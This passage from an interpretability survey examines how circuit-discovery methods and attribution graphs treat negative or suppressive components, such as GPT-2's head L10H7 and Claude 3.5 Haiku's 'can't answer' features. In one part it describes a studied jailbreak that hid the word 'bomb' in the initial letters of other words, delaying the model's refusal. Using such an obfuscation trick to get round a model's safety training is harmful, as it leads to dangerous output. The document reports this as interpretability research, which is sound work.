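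It is also unclear whether an unstable sign is an estimation error. Nikankin and colleagues suggest it may be noise, and for many weak edges it probably is. But some components, such as head L24H5 in Pythia 6.9B, do change sign depending on the prompt's content. Filtering out their edges would make the circuit more consistent but remove part of the mechanism.

### Mixing signed and absolute selection

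Nikankin and colleagues also observed that selecting edges by absolute score can include too many negative edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. Their solution, the positive-negative ratio (PNR), first takes a fixed fraction of the circuit's $k$ edges from the top of the signed ranking, then selects the rest by absolute score.

In the toy model, a ratio of 0.8, rounding up, makes the negative head enter fifth, and the mean distance is 0.28. A ratio of 0.5 makes it enter second, and the mean distance is 0.67. But even with a ratio of 0.8, the three-head circuit is perfectly faithful only because the omitted heads cancel. A ratio may therefore get the best CMD because of when it adds the negative edges, without necessarily giving the most accurate account of the mechanism at any particular size.

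Their other change replaces greedy search with integer linear programming (ILP), which looks for the connected set of at most $k$ edges with the highest total score. Suppose that $k$ is 2 and two edges lead into the logits, with scores of 3 and 2. Behind the weaker edge is one that scores 10 and connects it to the input, and behind the stronger edge is one that scores 1. Greedy search takes the 3 and then the 2, for a total of 5, while ILP takes the 2 and the 10, for a total of 12.

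Nikankin and colleagues tuned the methods on validation data and reported results on the public test sets. They used ILP with PNR for CMD, and ILP with bootstrapping for CPR. The baseline was greedy search, with absolute scores for CMD and signed scores for CPR.

| Task and model | CMD, baseline | CMD, ILP + PNR | CPR, baseline | CPR, ILP + bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.031 | 0.029 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
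| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.037 | 0.037 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.066 | 0.076 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.185 | 0.182 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.088 | 0.091 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each combination beat its baseline in four of the six cases, mostly by very little. For example, the CMD for Qwen on IOI improved only in the fourth decimal place. ILP was much better than greedy search at maximising the total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores are now the main limitation.

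The improvements in CMD are hard to attribute to the ratio rule (PNR). Four of the six cases improved on the test sets, and in those four, ILP with PNR had exactly the same CMD on the validation data as ILP alone. In the other two cases, both with Gemma-2, adding PNR improved on ILP alone in validation, but ILP with PNR did worse than the baseline on the test sets.

The validation results for different ratios are also strange. Every ratio from 0.6 to 0.9 gave the same scores as no ratio at all, while ratios from 0.3 to 0.55 mostly gave different ones. The ratio is supposed to be a minimum, so any circuit that satisfies 0.9 also satisfies 0.3. If the strict minimum doesn't change the best circuit, a looser one shouldn't either. There may be a problem in the implementation or the solver.

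The evidence for using the ratio rule with greedy search is somewhat better. On the IOI validation data, it lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022 in GPT-2 small and from 0.025 to 0.022 in Qwen. But it raised CMD in three of the other four cases, even though Nikankin and colleagues had tuned the ratio separately for each case on the same data.

With greedy search, bootstrapping raised CPR in all six validation cases. But on IOI, it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen while lowering it from 0.056 to 0.035 for Gemma-2. Bootstrapping removes edges with inconsistent signs, which seems to help when the goal is to find helpful edges. Those edges may still matter collectively for matching the model, even if each one is unreliable.

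The combination of all three methods did well in most cases on the shared task's private test data. One exception was Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, where Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the input version of EAP-IG. They suggest that removing inconsistent edges and mixing the two kinds of selection may act as regularisation, which makes the circuit behave more like the model. That may be true on some tasks, but the combination can also make the circuit behave less like the model, as it did here.

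### Learning which edges to keep

Mask-based methods avoid the choice between signed and absolute scores. They give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of original and ablated signal passing through it. Training adjusts all the values together to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty on the number of edges in use. Closeness is often measured by KL divergence. Both helpful and harmful edges can get high mask values, because a high value means only that keeping the edge is worth the penalty.

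Mueller and colleagues tested a method of this kind called Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS). On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen. Its CPR, which Edin and colleagues list as 0.97 and 0.98, was far below the 1.85 and 1.63 of the input version of EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, because UGS is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, not to collect only helpful edges. A CPR close to 1 is what we should expect from circuits that match the model at most sizes, though it would be a poor result for a method meant to maximise performance.

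These scores don't establish that UGS keeps the negative heads. The penalty on size can favour leaving them out. In the toy model with two possible answers, the complete set of six heads and any three positive heads both have a KL divergence of 0. The penalty is smaller for three heads than for six, so training would favour one of the incomplete circuits. This kind of cancellation is less likely in a real model when the mask is trained on the full output distribution, because the omitted heads would have to cancel on every token that matters and on every prompt.

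Training masks can also require so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could run UGS only on the two smallest models. One team in the shared task reduced the computing resources needed for a similar method by starting its mask from EAP-IG scores, then averaged the resulting scores with those from three versions of EAP. This ensemble achieved the highest CPR that Arad and colleagues list for IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43.

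## How do feature-level circuits show suppression?

Attention heads and neurons often do different things on different texts, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. Some researchers therefore build circuits from features, units that a separate network learns from the model's activity. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A feature-level circuit can show, for example, that recognising a famous name suppresses the model's tendency to refuse a question. But the usual graphs contain only active features, so they can miss suppression that turns a feature off completely.

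### How an attribution graph works

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a method that several later papers have adopted. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature's activation is 0 unless its input passes a threshold, and it is never negative.

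Transcoder training penalises feature activity as well as errors, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 of them are active per token.

Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the two agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of a test set that excluded the easiest predictions. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make three adjustments:

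- They add the transcoder's errors back in at each layer.
- They fix the attention patterns at the original model's values.
- They fix the normalisation scales in the same way.

The adjusted model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is now a simple sum. The attribution graph displays the terms of this sum. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

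$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input.

The adjusted model may work differently from the original even when their outputs are identical. Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

### What a negative edge means

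Since activations can't be negative, a negative edge between features means the source lowers the target's input. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. These features are suppressive but help with the task.

Other features are more like L10H7. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and often found features in late layers that activate just before a particular token and strongly lower that token's logit. One lowers the logit of "Austin" when it is the likely next token. They suspect that these features regulate confidence, but they don't know why the features are so common or why they appear only in late layers. A similar feature lowers the logit of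 "rabbit" but raises those of "ra" and "bit", so it may partly shift probability between ways of splitting the same word into tokens.

Entropy neurons are harder to represent. The graph holds the final normalisation scale fixed, so their main effect has no edge.

### How known names suppress "can't answer"

Lindsey and colleagues' clearest example of inhibition concerns questions about people. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph for this response, one group of features promotes naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect.

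Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate the "can't answer" features. So do "unknown name" features, which respond to the name's tokens and to a general feature for first names. Refusing therefore seems to be the default, and something must override it when the model can answer.

To find out what suppresses the "can't answer" features, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model the same question about Michael Jordan, which it answered correctly. They then traced the inputs to those features, which were now inactive or less active. Features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" features.

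They tested this account by changing the known-answer and known-entity features, and repeated the test with questions about academic papers.

| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Says it can't tell | Activate | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit | Sometimes gives answers such as "Hypothetical" |
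| A paper by Josh Batson | Says it can't name one | Activate | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Inhibit | Eventually refuses |

In the Karpathy example, some of the "known" features were weakly active even without intervention. Apparently, the well-known AI researcher's name activated these features, and they suppressed the model's refusal even though it lacked the information to answer.

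The interventions worked in both directions, which is good evidence that these features influence whether the model answers. However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also chose this example from their successes, and they found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

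These inhibition experiments usually set a feature to a negative multiple of its original activation, a value it could never have naturally, which makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the default features add 5 to a "can't answer" feature's input, and a "known entity" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of −1.75, so it subtracts 7. Setting the known-entity feature to 0 removes the inhibition and leaves an input of 5. Setting it to −4 adds 7, for an input of 12. A model that refuses at 12 might not refuse at 5, so the refusal wouldn't show that removing the inhibition is enough to cause one.

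### When suppression succeeds, the feature disappears

The same invented numbers show why a graph can miss inhibition. For simplicity, let the activation threshold be 0.

| "Known entity" activation | Amount added to the input of "can't answer" | Total input | "Can't answer" activation | Is "can't answer" in the graph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
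| 4 | −7 | −2 | 0 | No |

The graph contains an edge of −3.5 when suppression is partial. Complete suppression involves twice as much inhibition, but the edge is missing because its target is inactive. If the known-entity feature affects nothing else, pruning will remove it as well, because it has no path to the output. The remaining graph might show only how the name "Michael Jordan" promotes "basketball", even though the model would have refused without the inhibition.

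Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, as Lindsey and colleagues did to study the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt. But they have to know which of tens of millions of features to add, whereas a main attraction of the method is that it can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

A missing feature is also ambiguous, because it may have been suppressed or may have lacked positive input. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training, that hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku spelled out the word and started to comply before refusing. The graph couldn't show why the refusal features hadn't responded sooner.

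Comparing this graph with the one for a direct request suggested that the model hadn't yet combined "bomb" with the request to make one. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, the "harmful request" features became active and the model could refuse immediately. The refusal features were therefore probably missing an input rather than inhibited, but their absence alone couldn't show which.

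### How can one find a suppressed feature?

Ameisen and colleagues expect comparisons between pairs of prompts to be the main solution. For the known-entity circuit, they looked for features active on at least one of two prompts, one with a familiar name and one with an unfamiliar one. This works well if the experimenter can guess which difference matters. A pair that differs in some other way may leave the suppressed feature inactive on both prompts.

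They also suggest a less targeted search, ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active. In the invented example, ablating the known-entity feature raises the total input from −2 to 5 and activates the "can't answer" feature. But if two known-entity features each subtract 7, the total input is −9, and ablating either one leaves it at −2. Feature graphs often contain several features with similar roles, so the search would probably have to ablate them in groups.

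One might hope to avoid the problem by looking at the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on a prompt. However, many large weights connect features that are never active together and so never affect the output. To filter out these weights, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how often the two are active together:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

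If $i$ always prevents $j$ from activating, the product $a_j a_i$ is always 0, so the filter removes the weight. A large negative weight between two features that are never active together could therefore reflect either perfect inhibition or no interaction. Ablating $i$ on texts where $j$ has strong positive input would help distinguish the two.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared two prompts from the start. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia 70M and used the autoencoders' features and errors as nodes. They scored each node by the effect of counterfactual ablation, which they estimated with gradients, much as in edge attribution patching.

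Feature-level circuits include nodes and edges whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value, so those with strong negative effects stay in the circuit. In the diagram of a circuit for subject-verb agreement, for example, helpful components are blue and counterproductive ones are red.

One of these circuits, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of nodes manageable. We can't tell from the score how much of the shortfall comes from leaving out helpful nodes and how much from including harmful ones.

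This approach can find a suppressed feature if the feature is active on the replacement prompt. In the invented example, with the Jordan question as the original and the Batkin question as the replacement, the "can't answer" feature goes from 0 to 5, so it can receive a large score even though it is inactive on the original prompt.

The inhibitory edge should still score 0. Its estimate uses the slope of the "can't answer" feature on the Jordan prompt, where the total input is below the threshold and a small change in the known-entity feature has no effect. Swapping the two prompts would give the edge a nonzero score, because the "can't answer" feature is active on the Batkin prompt. The estimated change would then be −7, but the true change is −5 because the activation can't fall below 0. Running the method in both directions may therefore help find inhibition.

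For some tasks, Marks and colleagues have only one prompt, so they replace each feature's value with zero. An inactive feature is already at zero, so replacing its value changes nothing. This version of the method therefore misses suppressed features, as an attribution graph does.

They also give an example of features that help on one dataset and hurt on another. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, including many that detect gendered words. Ablating these 55 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on a balanced set of biographies. Together, they were negative on the balanced set, although the gender features among them had been useful on the training data.

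### What do pruning rules do with negative edges?

An attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. Ameisen and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1.
3. Add up the strengths of all paths from each node to the output logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability.
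4. Keep the nodes that account for about 80% of this influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

In the partially suppressed case above, the default features add 5 and the known-entity feature subtracts 3.5, so they get 59% and 41% of the influence on "can't answer". Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to 0 as an alternative. The default features would then get 100%, and pruning might remove the known-entity feature.

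Using absolute values keeps strong inhibitory edges, but the resulting scores don't show whether a node's overall effect is positive or negative. A feature that raises a logit by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another has no net effect, yet can still get a high score.

Weighting by probability also means that the more effectively a feature suppresses a wrong answer, the more likely pruning is to remove the edge responsible. Suppose "basketball" has a probability of 65% and "football" 2%. An edge that supplies a given share of the input to "basketball" then counts about 30 times as much as one that supplies the same share to "football".

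Later work mostly uses similar rules. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes an edge only if its absolute value is below a cut-off, so large negative edges remain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the graph to the 7,500 most influential features, then keeps the nodes that account for 80% of total influence and the edges that account for 98%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses thresholds of 80% and 95% with the open-source library circuit-tracer. If the last two papers calculate influence as Ameisen and colleagues do, they also keep negative edges according to size.

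*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) prunes by magnitude too, but it also builds graphs from ordinary neurons, whose activations can be negative. The sign of an edge then depends on the sign of the activation as well as the weight. A neuron with an activation of −2 and a weight of +1.5 has an edge of −3, even though increasing its activation would raise the target's input. The paper therefore describes each neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

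It is unclear how reliable negative edges are. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's predicted influence on later features and its actual effect. But they compared absolute values, so the test doesn't show whether the signs were right. They also divided each effect by the target's original activation, which isn't possible for a feature that became active only after the ablation. A useful follow-up would test positive and negative edges separately and count the features that become active.

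### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs also don't show suppression that works by changing where heads attend. On an IOI prompt, for example, the graph could show which name the later heads copy, but not how the S-Inhibition Heads reduce those heads' attention to the repeated name.

Negative heads such as L10H7 are also hard to see in these graphs, because attention heads aren't nodes. Each edge adds up all the direct paths between two nodes, including those that run through heads. Suppose one head copies "Mary" from earlier in the prompt and adds 3.0 to its logit, while L10H7 attends to the same token and subtracts 1.5. If both effects come from the same source node, the graph has a single edge of +1.5, which hides the suppression. One would have to split the edge by head to see the negative contribution.

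The jailbreak shows how much the treatment of attention can matter. When the model eventually refused, it began a new sentence with "However". In the graph, "new sentence" features appeared to promote that word, while refusal-related features suppressed it in favour of refusing directly with "I".

When Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to 0 and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped saying "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, the model continued to comply. From the first experiment alone, one would conclude that these features affect only the wording of the refusal, but they also seem to affect whether the model refuses at all.

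Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining attention with pairs of features, one at the position a head attends from and one at the position it attends to. Each pair's weight would show whether it raises or lowers the head's attention, so a graph could include pairs that inhibit attention. But if two positions each have 235 active features, there are about 55,000 possible pairs between them, and a model has many heads and positions. The relevant computation may also be spread across several heads, so the pairs for any one head could be misleading.

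## Should a circuit explanation include negative components?

Researchers disagree about whether heads like L10H7 belong in a circuit, and the answer depends on three questions. The first is whether the circuit should explain the right answer or the whole output distribution. The second is whether it has to predict what happens when someone changes the model or the prompt. The third is whether a head that does the same thing on all kinds of text can belong to one task's circuit.

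### The case for including them

Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour on a task is faithful to the whole model's. Researchers study the circuit in place of the model, so if the two behave differently, conclusions about the circuit may not hold for the model. McDougall and colleagues apply this reasoning to negative components, arguing that attribution methods that find only positive components won't explain the model's behaviour faithfully.

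In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the heads that promote the right name can explain why it beats the wrong name, but not why the model isn't more confident. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. Its lead over the wrong name implies that the wrong name gets only 1 or 2%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens. If removing the negative heads L10H7 and L11H10 raised only the right name's logit, and by 1, its probability would rise to about 72%. An increase of 1 is roughly the change in logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured in their circuit.

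The case for including negative components is stronger when the behaviour is unwanted. One of the tasks Hanna and colleagues use has prompts such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun minus the logit of the other one. A negative component on this task makes the model less biased. Someone who kept only the positive components would know what produces the bias but not what limits it. If a later version of the model were more biased, they couldn't tell whether the components producing the bias had become stronger or the opposing ones weaker.

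This argument assumes that the circuit should match the model's behaviour, including its confidence. Someone who only wants to know how the model can do the task needn't accept that assumption.

### Explaining only the ability

Wang and colleagues match each step of the procedure for solving IOI (list the names and drop the repeated one) to a class of heads, but the negative heads don't carry out any of the steps. They informally describe a complete circuit as one that contains all the nodes used to perform the task. It is a little odd to say that the model uses L10H7, a negative head, to perform IOI when the model performs better without that head.

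*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) applies a stricter standard. It groups heads that tend to be active together, then checks whether ablating a group does more damage than ablating random heads. In OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, ablating one group had a large effect in the wrong direction, 5.64 standard deviations from the random ablations. The paper concludes that a group whose ablation improves the loss "cannot be a real load-bearing circuit" on those inputs. By that standard, L10H7 isn't load-bearing on IOI. That seems right if the claim is about what the model needs to succeed, but a component can change the output a lot without being needed for success.

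Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, built a circuit from positive components only. They studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which of seven boxes. They first used path patching to find 90 heads, at each step adding the paths whose replacement most reduced the right object's probability. They then scored each head $v$ by

$$\frac{F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))}{F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))},$$

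where $F$ is accuracy and $K$ is a set of related heads, and dropped those that scored below 1%. That left 72 heads. Unlike the minimality test for IOI, this one keeps the sign, so a negative head fails it, if the path patching hasn't already excluded it.

They justify the choice only with a remark in brackets that the heads they keep contribute to performing the task. The choice does suit their main question of what enables the model to track the boxes and whether fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B do it the same way. They ran the 72-head circuit in Llama-7B and three fine-tuned models, then did the same with a 175-head circuit they found in Goat-7B, one of the fine-tuned models.

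| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy of 72-head circuit | Accuracy of 175-head circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 79% |

The larger circuit is more accurate than the full Llama-7B model, with a faithfulness of 1.17. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the heads outside the circuit are negative. They compare the result to earlier work on gender bias, in which a small share of a model's heads had a larger effect than the full model.

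The table also makes the smaller circuit's perfect score in Llama-7B less impressive. The larger circuit contains 54 of the smaller circuit's 72 heads and performs much better, so the smaller circuit must lack some heads that help. It still matches the model's performance, presumably because it also lacks heads that hurt.

The omitted heads may also matter when comparing models. Ablating everything outside the 175-head circuit raises Llama-7B's accuracy by 11 percentage points but lowers Goat-7B's by 1. Fine-tuning may have weakened the heads that had opposed the right answer. Prakash and colleagues have good evidence that it strengthened the signal from the heads that retrieve the object. When they copied those heads' outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B, Llama-7B became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. Both explanations could be true, but a stronger signal could also overcome opposition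 that hasn't changed. We can't distinguish these possibilities using a circuit that omits the opposing heads. So even a question about ability can require negative components if it is about why one model is better than another.

### Two aims and two measures

Mueller and colleagues think that both aims are legitimate but that it is a mistake to use one score for both, so they measure ability with CPR and closeness to the model with CMD. They note that some studies search for components with one aim and then evaluate the result with a metric suited to the other. The 72-head circuit seems to be an example, since its selection favoured heads that help, but it was evaluated on how closely it matched the model.

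This view resolves much of the disagreement about scores, since a circuit that outperforms the model meets one aim but not the other. However, CPR and CMD rate discovery methods over many circuit sizes. They don't settle whether a single circuit should include L10H7, so a researcher writing up that circuit still has to choose an aim.

Which components are negative depends on more than the choice of aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that the metric and the counterfactual prompts partly define the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI prompt with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. A head that lowers the logit of "John" helps with the usual version of the task but may do nothing for this one.

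Another part of their benchmark, on locating the variables that a model computes, leaves out every prompt that the model gets wrong. They suggest that an extension could explain the model's failures, much as CMD takes unwanted behaviour into account. Negative components could play a quite different role in such an extension, because a head that suppresses the model's top answer helps when that answer is wrong.

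### Does generality disqualify a head?

In IOI prompts, random tokens and web text, L10H7 suppresses predictions that repeat an earlier token. McDougall and colleagues conclude that its negative behaviour on IOI isn't specific to the task, and that a component can appear to run an algorithm for one task when it is following a more general pattern. One could therefore argue that L10H7 is no more part of the IOI circuit than the final layer normalisation is, because both affect the answer but would do the same thing if the model had never learned to identify indirect objects.

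But this argument would also exclude much of the rest of the circuit. Most of the name-copying heads raise the logit of the correct next token in repeated random sequences, which have no indirect objects. In GPT-2 medium, IOI and Colored Objects share most of their heads, and Merullo and colleagues argue that the model has a reusable subcircuit for inhibition and copying.

A general component can have a particular role in a task. Induction heads, for example, usually help to continue a repeated sequence. In IOI, they attend from the second "John" to the token after the first "John", and Wang and colleagues found that later heads use their output as a pointer to where the first "John" is. An explanation of IOI shouldn't leave these heads out just because their usual description doesn't cover what they contribute to the task.

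A better test is whether a component's contribution depends on the task being present. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traced which components feed into known parts of the IOI circuit, then checked how often the same components appear on similar prompts without the task. In layers 2 to 6, components from the published circuit appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the task. The rate fell by at most 19 points for each of the ten strongest components outside the circuit. In layers 7 and 8, the rate for published components fell by only about 15 points, so the test separates the two groups less well there. Rates for components in layer 0 hardly changed, in or out of the published circuit. The paper compares these components to a bias term, which contributes to every prompt.

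These results stop before layer 10, but L10H7 would probably pass such a test. McDougall and colleagues found that it selectively suppresses the right name only when the name-copying heads favour that name. The head follows a general rule, but it suppresses "Mary" because the rest of the circuit has predicted "Mary". A component that subtracted the same amount from "Mary" on every prompt would be much easier to exclude.

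The net score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues is also meant to separate task-specific components from general ones. It subtracts the damage that removing a circuit does to other tasks, but counts an improvement on another task as zero damage. Removing L10H7 would probably improve performance on repeated random sequences as well as on IOI, so the net score would include no damage from that task, even though the head is useful on ordinary text. The score is therefore a poor test of whether a negative head is general-purpose.

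L10H7's activity outside IOI should affect how a researcher describes the head, but it doesn't seem to be a good reason to leave the head out of the explanation. "Suppresses names that earlier heads predict" is accurate for IOI, and a researcher can add a broader description of what the head does elsewhere.

### Must the circuit predict interventions?

If a circuit only has to explain the model's usual answer on IOI prompts, the negative heads are fairly easy to leave out. McDougall and colleagues note that these heads don't suppress the correct name enough to change the model's top prediction. The heads are harder to leave out if the circuit also has to predict the effect of changing the model.

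A circuit explanation meant to predict the results of interventions should include any component that responds strongly to them, whatever the sign of its effect in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup and negative heads compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. An explanation limited to components with a clear positive effect in the intact model would omit those heads and wrongly predict a large fall.

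The circuit for tracking boxes has a similar gap. When Prakash and colleagues removed the seven heads that pass on the object's position, the full Llama-7B model was still 23% accurate, but the circuit was only 2% accurate. They suggest that the model has other helpful heads or backups. This result supports adding components to the circuit, but it doesn't show that the missing components are negative heads, because the test didn't isolate them.

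Changing the prompt gives more mixed evidence. Wang and colleagues used their account to design prompts that should make GPT-2 small more likely to choose the wrong name. The model finds the right name by detecting which name is repeated, so they repeated both names by adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The control prompts had an extra sentence that mentioned John instead.

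| Prompts | Logit difference | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Usual IOI prompts | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence mentions John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence mentions Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

This was a successful prediction, and it didn't need the negative heads. A circuit with only the helpful heads would have led to the same idea, which supports the view that such a circuit is good enough for many purposes. (As Wang and colleagues admit, someone could have thought of these prompts without any circuit.)

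Negative heads might still help to explain the size of the effect, and these prompts could show which description of L10H7 is better. If the head simply lowers the right name's logit, removing it should reduce the model's errors. If it lowers the logit of whichever name earlier heads raise, it should often lower the wrong name's logit on the prompts that the model gets wrong, and removing it could make the model more confident in some of those errors. Wang and colleagues don't report what the negative heads do on these prompts, but this would be easy to measure.

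### What happens if someone removes L10H7?

If an engineer decides to remove L10H7 because it lowers the IOI score, the result they expect will depend on which account of the head they have read.

| Account of L10H7 | Expected effect on IOI | Expected effect on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from a supposedly complete circuit | None | None |
| Lowers the right name | Logit difference rises | No prediction |
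| Suppresses repeats that earlier layers predict | Logit difference rises, but L11H10 offsets part of the gain | Worse where a predicted repeat is wrong, better where it is right |

The first account is wrong about IOI. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues tested, removing L10H7 and keeping L11H10 raised the logit difference by 0.17 or 0.65, depending on which of their two figures for the intact circuit is correct. But removing the head helps the engineer little, because GPT-2 small already prefers the right name on nearly every prompt.

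The model gets worse on ordinary text without the head. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the head's direct effect, loss rose by about 0.01, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 1%. (A footnote in their paper implies a rise of more than 0.05, which doesn't fit their main result.) Removing the whole head would also change its indirect effects, but most of its effect on the loss is direct.

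The 5% of completions where the head matters most account for half of its total reduction in loss, so removing it should raise the loss on those completions by an average of at least 0.1. They include cases like the sentence about Adobe users, where the model without the head would put more probability on a second "Adobe" and less on "passwords". But on nearly half of all completions, removing the head would lower the loss, so an engineer who tried a few dozen prompts could easily conclude that the removal was harmless.

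As the second row of the table shows, a circuit can include L10H7 and correctly label it as a head that makes the right name less likely, yet still give no warning about ordinary text. This example is therefore not a decisive argument for including negative heads in circuits. The engineer needed a test on ordinary text, or an account of the head based on one. Helpful heads need such a test too, because a circuit for one task shows little about what else its heads do. Listing L10H7 with its sign would at least have given the engineer a reason to ask why the model has such a head.

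### What should a circuit report state?

Researchers don't have to agree on any of this to publish circuits that others can interpret. A report can give enough information for readers with a different aim to see what they would add or remove:

- The metric, the prompts and the replacement values. These determine which components count as negative. It also helps to define the word, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "negative components" for ones that suppress incorrect answers, which would be helpful components on IOI.
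- The selection rule at every stage, including whether it used signed or absolute effects. Prakash and colleagues do this well. Their report makes clear that both the search and the pruning favoured positive heads, so a reader can anticipate that the circuit might outperform the model.
- How the researchers combined effects across token positions and prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that effects with opposite signs at different positions can cancel. If a head adds 1.0 at one position and subtracts 0.9 at another, its total is only 0.1, and even a rule based on absolute totals may drop it. The paper checks for this by comparing two rankings, one that takes absolute values before adding across positions and one that takes them afterwards.
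- The signed effects of the strongest components left out, both one at a time and together.

Removing negative components together can have a much larger effect than removing them separately. If the intact circuit of Wang and colleagues scores 3.10, the separate effects of removing its two negative heads add up to only 0.2, but removing both raises the score by 0.97.

For circuits made of edges, listing every omitted edge would be impractical, since even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges. A report could instead list the omitted edges with the largest positive and negative effects, then give the circuit's score after restoring all the omitted negative edges at once. That would show how much of the original score depends on leaving them out.
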